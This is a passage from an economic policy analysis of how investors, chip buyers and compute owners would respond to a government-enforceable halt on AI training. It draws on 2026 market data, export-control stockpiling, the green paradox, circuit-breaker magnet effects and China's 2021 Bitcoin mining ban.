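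Share prices provide almost no evidence of how investors responded to the White House accord of 29 September, in which Nvidia and five AI companies accepted voluntary internal controls and outside auditors. Nvidia and AMD were up by at most 0.8% before trading opened that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, but the White House meeting had not yet taken place. Nvidia had also added $150 billion to its share buyback programme the day before, which is a more obvious reason for a small rise.

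The four largest cloud companies barely changed their investment plans for 2026 between July and the end of October. But the pauses were short and partial, and the companies kept selling the models they had, so this doesn't show how investment would change under a halt that governments could enforce.

### The chip bills and the crisis at Nvidia

The three chip bills advanced through Congress in November and December 2026, during a leadership crisis at Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* dates the start of the crisis to 29 October. That day, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, was passing information to Beijing. China denies the allegation. Huang admitted an affair on 8 November, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

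Exame's *Bolsa americana tem reação comedida à saída de Huang; Nvidia reduz perdas* (2026) gives the share-price moves for 9 and 10 November. AskTraders' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.7% After Lawmaker Accuses Huang of 'Willful Blindness'* gives the moves for 23 November and 2 December.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's shares | Company news | Political and market news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | −4.3% | Huang's admission and the board's inquiry, both the day before | Sponsors call for the bills to go into the defence package |
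| 10 November | −5.5% | Independent directors hire lawyers | Expected regulation worries bond investors |
| 12 November | −4.3% | Huang resigns | House Speaker sees a "developing consensus" on chip controls |
| 23 November | +31.5% | The board reinstates Huang | No major news on the bills |
| 24 November | −5.9% | Investors absorb the previous day's jump | Tariff fears, growing support for the bills |
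| 25 November | About −4% | Smuggling allegations continue | A research firm calls passage a matter of "when" |
| 2 December | −2.7% during trading | Lawmakers criticise Huang's testimony | Treasury yields above 5% |
| 4 December | −4% before trading opened | Huang's Senate hearing the day before | Bills cleared for the defence package, OpenAI's revenue shortfall |

The scandal helped the bills. Several sponsors cited it when they called for a vote, The Korea Times reported. A fall in Nvidia's shares on a day of bad news for Huang might therefore reflect some fear of the bills, and statistics can't easily separate the effects of the scandal from those of the bills.

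AMD's share price can partly separate the effect of the bills from that of the scandal, because the bills would affect AMD but the scandal did not involve it. On 12 November, when Huang resigned, AMD rose about 1% and Broadcom 4%, according to Business Today's *Nvidia shares crash over 10% after Jensen Huang's exit*. Investors seem to have been reacting that day to Nvidia's leadership rather than to new rules for the whole industry. When the board brought Huang back, Nvidia's market value rose by about $950 billion in one session, by a rough calculation. A $40 billion loss from the bills would be undetectable among swings of that size.

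The losses on 24 November look more like a reaction to worries about policy. A fund that tracks semiconductor shares lost 8.3%, more than Nvidia did, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) from the German investor site aktiencheck. The article names the bills as one trigger but also mentions fears about tariffs, which would hurt many more chip companies than the bills would. AMD, Micron and Intel fell with Nvidia on 2 December, but IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Slides as Lawmakers Accuse Jensen Huang of Willful Blindness* notes that rising Treasury yields were hurting expensive technology shares anyway.

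Nobody knows how much each day's news changed the odds of the bills passing. On 25 November the research firm TS Lombard thought passage nearly certain, though perhaps not until early 2027, according to finanzen.at's *The Nvidia Scandal Set Off a Chip Crackdown in Congress* (2026). Eight days later, the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. If the true odds rose from 65% to 95% in early December, the share price should have moved by less than a third of the bills' full effect.

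Even with perfect data, researchers could learn little about the cost of tracking chips, because the Chip Security Act advanced alongside two bills that would restrict sales directly, and investors had much more reason to fear those. To isolate the effect of a tracking requirement, a researcher would need it to advance alone on a day without other market-moving news.

### What bond investors charged

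A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a safe benchmark, usually quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Roughly, spread = yearly probability of default × share of the money lost in a default, which is the h × L formula applied to every cause of default. Bond yields are also a better guide than share prices to the cost of building data centres, because developers will have to pay close to these yields when they next borrow.

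After the Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, several bond investors linked wider spreads to expected AI regulation, and some thought stricter rules could widen them further, according to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*, a Reuters analysis from 10 November. The average spread on risky American corporate bonds had reached 348 basis points on 5 November, the highest since May 2025. Bonds for Helios, a data centre that Galaxy Digital is developing in Texas, sold in late July at a yield of 9.875%. By 5 November their price had fallen to 89.25 cents on the dollar, raising the yield to 13%.

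If regulation caused all of the rise at Helios, and bondholders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default (an assumed figure), the yearly probability of default would have risen by about five percentage points. But CoreWeave's bonds had fallen heavily before the election. Their yield rose from 9.675% in June to 15% by mid-October, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Investors blamed the company's debts, its dependence on outside money and the risk that its chips would be obsolete before new data centres opened. They also worried about political controversy over data centres. By early December the yield was around 17.5%, so about two thirds of the increase came before anyone knew who would control Congress.

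The differences between borrowers are also informative. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. These are measured changes over the three months to early December, with medians for groups of bonds:

| Borrower | Rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
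| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl, a data centre that Amazon rents | 61 |
| Data-centre projects as a whole | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios, which CoreWeave rents | 290 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 |

Black Pearl and Helios are both in west Texas, so a state or federal restriction on data centres should threaten them in similar ways. The 229-point gap between them probably has more to do with their tenants. Investors trust Amazon to keep paying rent and are less sure about CoreWeave. Oracle's spread rose far more than Amazon's because Oracle's debts are much larger than the cash its business produces. Fear of regulation may also have contributed, since a halt would do the most damage to companies with little money in reserve.

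Texas provided a more direct test of a restriction's effect in August 2026, when it paused approvals for connecting data centres to its grid. Such a pause hurts developers still waiting for power but may help those that already have it, because they face fewer new competitors. The Helios bonds were on sale just before the pause and lost value afterwards, but CoreWeave's own bonds also fell, so the drop isn't strong evidence of the pause's effect. The Reuters comparison covers three months from early September, so it can't show the first reaction. CNA reports that Ben Emons of the investment adviser FedWatch Advisors expected data centres delayed in Texas to be built in another state instead.

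A delay in getting power can make borrowing more expensive. In late November the rating agency S&P lowered its rating on Edged Compute's bonds by one notch, after problems with power transmission delayed the opening of its Chicago data centre until 2028. Lenders might view a halt in training similarly if it left a finished data centre without a paying tenant.

Interest rates on secured loans give a rough upper limit on how likely lenders thought a halt was. CoreWeave expected to pay 7–7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, according to CNA. Treasury yields were about 5%, so lenders were charging around 2–2.5 points for all risks combined. If a halt would destroy 90% of what they were owed, 2.5 points would the cover the expected loss only if lenders put the yearly probability of a halt at about 2.8% or less, even ignoring all other risks. Their estimate could be wrong. Controls that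 let an authority switch off the chips would also make the chips worse security for a loan.

AI companies issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, including $279 billion from the big cloud companies. If borrowers had to pay an extra 118 basis points on the remaining $221 billion or so, it would cost them about $2.6 billion a year. This is a rough ceiling on the effect of wider spreads from all causes, and fear of a halt probably explains only a small part of it.

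Karen Choi of the investment firm Capital Group told Reuters that political uncertainty could affect investment from 2028 to 2030 or later, but was unlikely to change plans for 2027 much, because companies had already committed the money. The real-options argument predicts the same pattern, because a firm that is still choosing a site has more to gain by waiting than one that has already poured the foundations. Looking only at next year's capital spending would therefore miss most of the delay.

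### What companies disclose and what insurance leaves out

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 ought to be a good place to look for the risk of a halt, because a company selling shares to the American public has to disclose the main risks to its business. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) discusses possible nationalisation together with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic also says that opposition to data centres has become better organised across jurisdictions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable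 Catastrophic AI Incident*.

These warnings are closer to a general fear of politics than to a priced risk of a government halt, because they include no probability or expected loss. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so a long list of possible risks doesn't show which ones investors demand a higher return for.

Anthropic's commitments show who would lose money if AI development were halted. The company owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them, thezvi reports. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computing. The $450 billion averages $45–64 billion a year, so the $132 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June would cover roughly two to three years of payments if its revenue stopped and it paid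 for nothing else.

Unless the contracts excuse payment when a government intervenes, a halt would first hurt Anthropic's shareholders, while the data-centre owners kept collecting rent. If the company ran out of money, the loss would extend beyond shareholders. Missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Broadcom, which guarantees Anthropic's leases of chips and equipment, has the highest median spread of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, at 123 basis points, and its investors are already considering what happens if Anthropic can't pay.

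Insurance would probably cover little of the loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is about damage done by AI, but ordinary policies also offer little protection against a halt. Standard American property policies exclude seizure by government order. Cover for lost income usually requires physical damage, and American courts mostly rejected claims from businesses that closed under pandemic orders but had no such damage. Political-risk insurance covers expropriation, but investors mainly buy it for projects abroad.

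### Compensation and the taxpayer

A government could make readiness less frightening to investors by promising to pay them if it ordered a halt. If it covered a share c of the loss, the extra return they needed would fall from hL to

hL × (1 − c)

If the annual chance of a halt (h) is 1%, a halt wipes out 90% of the investment's value (L), and the government covers half the loss, the extra return investors need drops from 0.9 to 0.45 percentage points. Twenty million chips at $37,500 each are worth $750 billion, so a halt would cost investors and the treasury about $338 billion each. The treasury's expected cost is about $3.4 billion a year, but a normal budget would not show it as spending until the halt happened.

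Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is a useful precedent because the government ordered the shutdown of expensive equipment that was operating legally. In 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the extension, closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The owners sued, and by 2016 they were reportedly seeking around €19 billion. That year the constitutional court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the owners were entitled to compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension.

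The government and the companies settled in 2021 for about €2.43 billion, roughly 13% of the sums claimed. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion of this and RWE €880 million. Companies have an incentive to claim too much, so the settlement probably covered a larger share of their real loss. The delay also reduced its value, since at a discount rate of 7%, a payment that arrives ten years late is worth about half as much. In the chip example, a promise to cover half the loss would then cover only a quarter, and investors would still need an extra 0.68 points. A promise would have to specify the amount and the payment date in advance to lower the cost of capital by much.

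American chip owners could not assume that a court would compensate them for a halt. The constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, but courts are usually more lenient towards rules that only limit how property is used. Shareholders might therefore do better under nationalisation than under a long halt that left them owning idle machines.

Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that owners who expect full compensation build too much on property the government may need to take. Similarly, a developer whose whole loss was covered would have no financial reason to prefer data centres that could switch to other work during a halt. One remedy, suggested by the German court's focus on investments made in reliance on an official promise, is to cover only chips bought before the halt law passed. Another is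 to charge operators a yearly premium, which in the example would be 0.45% of the chips' value. Investors would then again bear the expected cost, and taxpayers would bear the risk that the government had set the premium too low.

Compensation could also affect h. A finance minister who knew that an order to stop would cost the treasury $338 billion would have a strong reason to ask for more evidence first. That would reassure investors but make the infrastructure less likely to be used in time.

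## Buying chips ahead of export controls

Chip buyers can weaken a new rule by taking delivery before it applies. If a government announced in 2027 that every AI chip sold from 2030 must carry built-in controls, buyers who disliked the controls would have three years to buy chips without them. US export controls offer the best evidence of how far buyers would go, because Chinese companies have spent much of the time since 2018 expecting a new round. When they had long warning, they stockpiled enough to last a year or two. But reported orders exaggerate the effect, since much of what was ordered in the best-documented rush was never delivered.

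### Huawei's stockpile

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, began buying extra American chips at the end of 2018, soon after Canadian police arrested its finance chief. By May 2020 it had enough of its most essential US parts, Intel's server processors and Xilinx's programmable chips, to last one and a half to two years, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). Huawei itself disclosed spending of 167.4 billion yuan (about $23 billion). Its inventories rose about 73% in 2019 while its revenue rose 19%, so ordinary growth can't explain most of the increase.

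*Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an analyst's estimate that Huawei normally accounted for 8–9% of world demand for chips. It also cites reports that the company had stockpiled between three months' and a year's worth of its own supply. By a rough calculation, that is 2–9% of the chips the world buys in a year.

The full cut-off came on 15 September 2020, when a US rule took effect barring foreign chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei without a licence. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, reportedly planned to stop their deliveries that day (Chan, 2020). Huawei told Chinese phone operators that it had enough parts to build base stations in 2021 and beyond (Arise News' *Huawei Hoarded 5G Chips Before Trump Sanctions, Says Bloomberg*).

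Huawei's stockpile did much less for its phones, which use far more chips and go out of date sooner. Growth in its consumer sales slowed to 3.3% in 2020, and the next year those sales fell by about half, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor brand. The group's cash flow fell 61.5% from the year before, to $5.4 billion, a drop of roughly $8.6 billion that Fortune (2021) attributes to the rush for chips.

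### AI chips, memory and machines

There is little evidence of stockpiling before the first US controls on AI chips in 2022. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* names one cloud company in Shanghai, AI-Galaxy, that bought Nvidia's A100 chips before the ban. Buyers had little warning, because the US government told Nvidia in late August to stop exporting its two best chips and the order took effect immediately.

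Chinese technology companies had more warning in 2023. By that August, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips amid fears of tighter rules (Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s, a weakened version of the A100, due that year. The other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024, but the US extended its controls to the A800 in October 2023.

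Nvidia attributed the orders to routine spending, saying in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order months ahead. Its accounts support this. Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion to $10.3 billion in the financial year to January 2024, but its sales elsewhere rose faster, and their share fell from about 21% to 17%. Demand for AI chips had risen worldwide after the success of ChatGPT. However, these figures are based on billing addresses, so they may miss Chinese purchases invoiced through Singapore.

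Chinese companies stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, before the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reports that purchases increased from early 2024 and that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Some of this was probably ordinary demand from Chinese firms making more AI chips of their own. According to CSIS research summarised by TrendForce, Huawei may have bought much of the HBM it thought it needed for a full year's production by the time the restrictions came in.

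Sales of chipmaking machines rose even more clearly. China's share of system sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, as Dutch licence rules came into force. It was nearly half in each of the first three quarters of 2024, then fell to 27% in the last. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment from all suppliers rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. ASML said it had filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders in earlier years and was catching up while other customers postponed theirs. Chinese factories were also expanding production of older kinds of chip. Whatever the motive, these machines can run for decades, so a stock of them would undermine a limit on chip production for much longer than a stock of chips would undermine a limit on training.

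### The rush for H20s

The best-documented rush came before the US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a ban since 2024, and asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, but only several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived in time (Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*). techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025) gives a larger figure of at least $16 billion ordered in the first three months of the year.

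Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares the $16 billion of orders with Nvidia's $17.1 billion of sales in China over the whole previous financial year. Comparing orders with sales makes the jump look bigger than it was. By the figures given earlier, Nvidia would have delivered $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April without the ban. Its sales in China had been growing by about two thirds a year, and at that pace an ordinary quarter in early 2025 would have brought in about $5.9 billion. The excess is roughly $1.2 billion, though it could be somewhat more because the $7.1 billion counts only H20s.

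Even that excess had two causes. DeepSeek's models had become popular since January, and Tencent added them to its WeChat app in February, which greatly increased its need for computing power. One Chinese executive also told Nikkei Asia that every major technology company had been stockpiling H20s in advance. A company could have both motives, because it loses little by buying chips early if it needs them anyway.

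| Purchase | Warning before the cut-off | Size of the stock or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's key US parts | About 21 months | 18–24 months of use |
| A800 chips | At least 2 months | $1 billion due in 2023, $4 billion due later |
| Huawei's HBM | About 10 months | About 12 months of production |
| H20 chips | More than 3 months | A year's supply requested, only part of it delivered |

In the two Huawei cases, the company stockpiled about as many months' supply of chips as it had months of warning. Two cases at one company can't establish a rule, but they suggest that how much a buyer can stockpile depends at least as much on the length of the warning as on the buyer's determination.

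### What arrived after the controls

Companies that run out of legal chips can turn to smugglers. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. These chips have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The earlier figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone matches the median estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

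The totals are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. CSIS's much higher figure, more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips obtained through grey markets since 2022, probably includes legal exports. Nvidia designed those chips to be legal to sell in China, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts roughly a million legal deliveries of Nvidia chips in 2024 alone.

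Epoch AI estimates that all the H20s China imported before the ban, worth almost $18 billion, had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Smugglers brought in about three times as much computing power. So even if every H20 had been stockpiled, smuggling after the controls would have mattered more than buying before them. Stricter enforcement could change this, because a company that expects tracking to end smuggling has more reason to stock up beforehand.

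Measured against a halt, 660,000 H100s would be enough for 66 training runs of about 10²⁶ operations in a year.

### The green paradox

Climate economists have a theory, called the "green paradox", of why a limit announced for later can increase use now. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today or keep it to sell later. A law that will restrict oil in 2050 makes keeping it less attractive, so owners sell more today, the price falls and people burn more.

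Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, set out a simple version in which oil costs nothing to extract. The price must then rise each year at the rate of interest, or every owner would prefer to sell at once or to wait. Yearly sales are

q(t) = δηS₀e^(−δηt)

where S₀ is the total stock, δ the rate of interest and η the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With δ at 3% and η at 0.59, owners sell about 1.8% of the stock in the first year and gradually less after that.

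Suppose a law passed in 2010 caps oil sales from 2050 at 17% of their starting level. Without the law, sales would not fall that low until about 2110. Between those dates, the cap makes owners sell less than they otherwise would, by about 14% of the whole stock according to a rough calculation from the formula. They sell part of that oil before 2050 instead, and the rest after 2110.

The 17% comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, which aimed to cut US emissions by 83% by 2050. Congress debated it in 2009 and 2010 but never passed it. Norman and Schlenker compared the price of oil futures with a prediction market's daily odds that the bill would pass, and found that futures fell when the odds rose. They estimate that passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%. The debate alone raised it by one to three days' worth.

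Other evidence suggests that the effect is weaker or that something else outweighs it. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, studied the years between the announcement of the US Acid Rain Program and its start. They found that coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but found no evidence that sulphur dioxide emissions rose. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* uses two energy models that include investors' reactions. In these models, investors who expect strict rules put less money into equipment that would become useless, and this outweighs the early selling for a wide range of policies.

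Oil is an imperfect comparison for chips, because the stock of oil is fixed while factories keep making chips. But the effect may not depend on scarcity. *Announcing climate policy* shows that an early announcement can raise emissions even when fuel is plentiful, because households change how much they save before a carbon tax arrives. A more important difference is that chip factories often have no spare capacity, so buyers who hoard chips mostly take them from other buyers and push up the price, and the total number hardly changes. Over several years, high prices would encourage new factories and fear of a halt would discourage them, but nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

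Training runs may be a closer parallel to oil than chips are. A developer that expected a cap on training in 2030 would have a reason to finish its largest runs in 2029. The resulting models would not wear out, anyone with the weights could copy them, and chip controls would not remove them.

### The magnet effect

The system would also need a trigger, and a publicly known trigger can itself cause a rush. Stock exchanges have this problem with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount. Traders who fear being locked in may sell as the limit approaches and so push the price towards it, which economists call the magnet effect.

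China tried a circuit breaker for four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. and reached 7% less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after the market reopened. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) reports that shares had lost more than 10% of their value, with no major economic news to explain the fall.

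Using second-by-second data on index futures, Jian and colleagues found that a sudden jump in price became more likely near the circuit breaker's limit, but volatility and the chance of a further small fall did not increase. Traders wanted to trade more as a halt approached, but offers to take the other side did not increase. The pattern did not appear in an earlier period, when the index made a similar move but there was no circuit breaker. Studies of other markets have produced conflicting evidence on whether the effect exists.

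The idea goes back to a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. A trader who has to sell a lot of shares would normally spread the sales out to avoid depressing the price. But if the market might close before the trader finishes, it makes sense to sell sooner, even at a worse price.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar result in a market where investors have no such pressing need to sell. In its model, some investors are pessimistic and others are optimistic, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. Nobody can trade during a halt, so the optimists can't safely hold shares bought with borrowed money through one. They sell as prices approach the limit, and prices come to reflect the pessimists' views. The circuit breaker therefore makes prices more likely to reach the limit. This effect is negligible when prices are far from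 the limit and generally grows as they approach it, until they are so close that they would almost certainly reach it even without a circuit breaker.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang therefore warn in their 2017 draft that regulators who set the limit using data from before the rule existed will badly underestimate how often it will be reached. The same might be true of a halt on AI. If governments promised to stop all training once any company's model passed a particular danger test, a developer close to that point might hurry to finish its run and cut back on safety work, which would make a halt more likely. The evidence from stock markets doesn't show how strong this effect would be, because selling shares takes seconds and training a frontier model takes months.

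Changing what triggers a halt may reduce the rush to buy chips beforehand. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that prices are drawn less strongly towards a halt when volatility triggers it than when a price level does. A halt authority could likewise consider how quickly a developer was adding chips or lengthening its training runs, as well as whether it had passed a fixed total. Alternatively, it could decide at its discretion, without a set trigger. Developers would then have no threshold to race towards, but investors would face more of the uncertainty that makes them postpone projects.

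### How long a stockpile stays useful

A stockpile runs out faster if its owner's needs are growing. If it holds S years of supply at today's rate of use, and use grows continuously at a rate g, it lasts

t = ln(1 + gS) / g years.

If a company's use of chips doubles every ten months, as the total computing power of Nvidia's chips does, its continuous annual growth rate, g, is about 0.83. The company would use up a year's supply, measured at its starting rate of use, in less than nine months and two years' supply in about 14 months. If use stayed constant, as with base stations, the same stocks would last one and two years.

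Chips also fall behind newer ones and eventually fail. Epoch AI puts their typical life at 3–6 years. The table assumes that chips retire at an even rate between those ages, that the speed of new chips at a given price doubles every two years, and that the world's total AI computing power doubles every ten months. The stockpile starts with 10% of that total.

| Years after purchase | Speed compared with a new chip | Chips still working | Share of the world's AI computing |
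|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 100% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 35% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 18% | 33% | 0.05% |

Storing chips unused is therefore expensive. On these assumptions, a $37,500 chip loses about $11,000 of its value in the first year, so storing 100,000 of them for that year would cost about $1.1 billion, plus $375 million if the money could have earned 10% elsewhere. That is roughly a hundred times the yearly cost of the location checks described earlier. A buyer that installs the chips at once avoids most of the loss, which is presumably why Chinese companies talked about stockpiling while building data centres as fast as they could.

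This decline makes stockpiling look like a minor problem for export controls, whose purpose is to keep China behind companies that continue to get better chips. If a worldwide halt stopped the production of new chips, however, a stockpile would keep its share of the world's computing power until the chips wore out. Unused chips would probably last longer than the table suggests.

The computing needed for a dangerous training run doesn't rise when other people get faster machines. If someone hid 100,000 H100s and a third of them still worked after five years, that third could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

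### Remedies and what they cost

In every episode above, buyers feared losing their supply. A rule that only tracked chips would give most of them much less reason to hoard, because they could keep buying after it took effect. Only buyers who planned to smuggle chips, distrusted whoever received the data, or expected tracking to lead to a halt would have a reason to pay extra for untracked ones. The risk of hoarding comes mainly from exempting chips that buyers already own, as the Chip Security Act partly does.

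Short notice limits how many chips can be delivered before an export control takes effect, but it doesn't stop buyers from expecting one. The sudden H20 ban kept many of the chips out of China and left Nvidia with unsold stock, yet it surprised few of the buyers. A law or treaty can't take effect without warning, because legislators have to debate it first.

Governments could instead freeze deliveries while they decide. Beijing did something similar in January 2026, when it asked some companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips to prevent stockpiling before it settled its policy, according to a report by The Information cited by RTÉ. A freeze on all Nvidia's data-centre sales would delay about $30 billion of revenue a month, at the rate the company reported for the quarter to July 2026. Few governments would accept that delay for a system they might never use.

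**Retroactive registration** would require owners to declare every AI chip, whenever they bought it, which would remove the advantage of having bought early. The first count would cost about $19 million if the 20 million chips assumed earlier were spread over 4,000 sites and each site needed 40 hours of a manager's time at $118 an hour. This estimate is rough, because the number of hours is invented, and it excludes the cost of checking the declarations. Owners with something to hide would lie, and if 1% of the chips went undeclared, the missing 200,000 would be enough for 20 runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each. Officials would have to compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records and investigate the gaps.

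Registering chips also doesn't limit how they are used. Fitting controls to registered chips would cost around $550 per chip, by the earlier estimate. Owners who bought their chips legally might also demand compensation, though requiring people to report property is much easier to defend in court than ordering them to stop using it.

**Tracking before limits** means having the register and location checks running before anyone proposes a cap. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on exported chips that governments could put in place in about a year, and IAPS thinks location checks would work better alongside a central register. This would cost up to about $15 million a year, as for the Chip Security Act, plus whatever companies spend. That is small compared with the burden of waiting, since each quarter's delay adds about 2.4 million chips that someone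 must later find.

Location checks are especially weak against hoarders because a chip in a warehouse is switched off and can't respond to a signal. CSIS points out that even the big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Inspectors would have to visit stored chips or put seals on their crates. That would be cheap if a few large buyers held most of the stored chips, but expensive if thousands of small buyers did.

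Buyers might also see tracking as the first step towards a cap and start hoarding chips as soon as a government proposed it. The best way to prevent this is to have the register include chips bought before it began, so that buyers gain nothing by buying early. But a national register covers only the chips inside the country, and their owners could still send them abroad.

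## China's 2021 Bitcoin mining ban and the relocation of computing

A company that dislikes a country's rules on computing can leave. The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, imposed when the country hosted nearly half of the world's mining. Global mining capacity fell by more than a third but had almost recovered within about six months. AI data centres are much harder to move. By a rough calculation, moving one that uses 100 megawatts would cost about $1.3 billion, far more than registers and inspections would cost its owner. Fear of a halt might still lead a company to build its next one abroad.

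### The ban and the recovery

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a mathematical puzzle. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects newly issued coins. The network's total guessing speed is called its hashrate, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China's share of world Bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The government announced the ban in May 2021, and provinces closed mines in June. The ban formally took effect in September, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023).

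Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that world hashrate fell 38% in June. That was roughly China's share before the crackdown, so most Chinese miners probably switched off. The table gives the centre's estimates of each country's share.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
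| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the hashrate's lowest point at 57 exahashes a second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had reached 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. The June low suggests a fall of about 70%, not 38%, but it is a single-day estimate, and daily estimates are noisy because they depend on how many puzzles miners happen to solve. The June average also includes days before many of the mines closed.

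The ban gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that it pays out about the same number of coins however many machines are mining. With 38% of the capacity gone, each remaining machine would earn on average about 61% more coins (1 ÷ 0.62). If only one country halted AI training, rents for AI chips would probably rise everywhere else for a similar reason.

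Trucks carried machines over the border into Kazakhstan, where even small mining companies were flooded with calls from Chinese owners looking for space. The boom strained the country's grid. After power cuts in late 2021 and a week without internet in January 2022, the Kazakh government raised taxes on mining and went after unregistered miners. The American share of Bitcoin mining had doubled in the first half of 2021, mostly before China's crackdown, so the ban sped up a shift already under way but doesn't explain all of it.

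### How researchers located the miners

Miners usually join pools, which combine their machines' work and share out the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each member connects. Four pools, with about 37% of the world's hashrate between them, gave the Cambridge researchers their hashrate totals by location. The researchers used these to estimate each location's share of the whole network.

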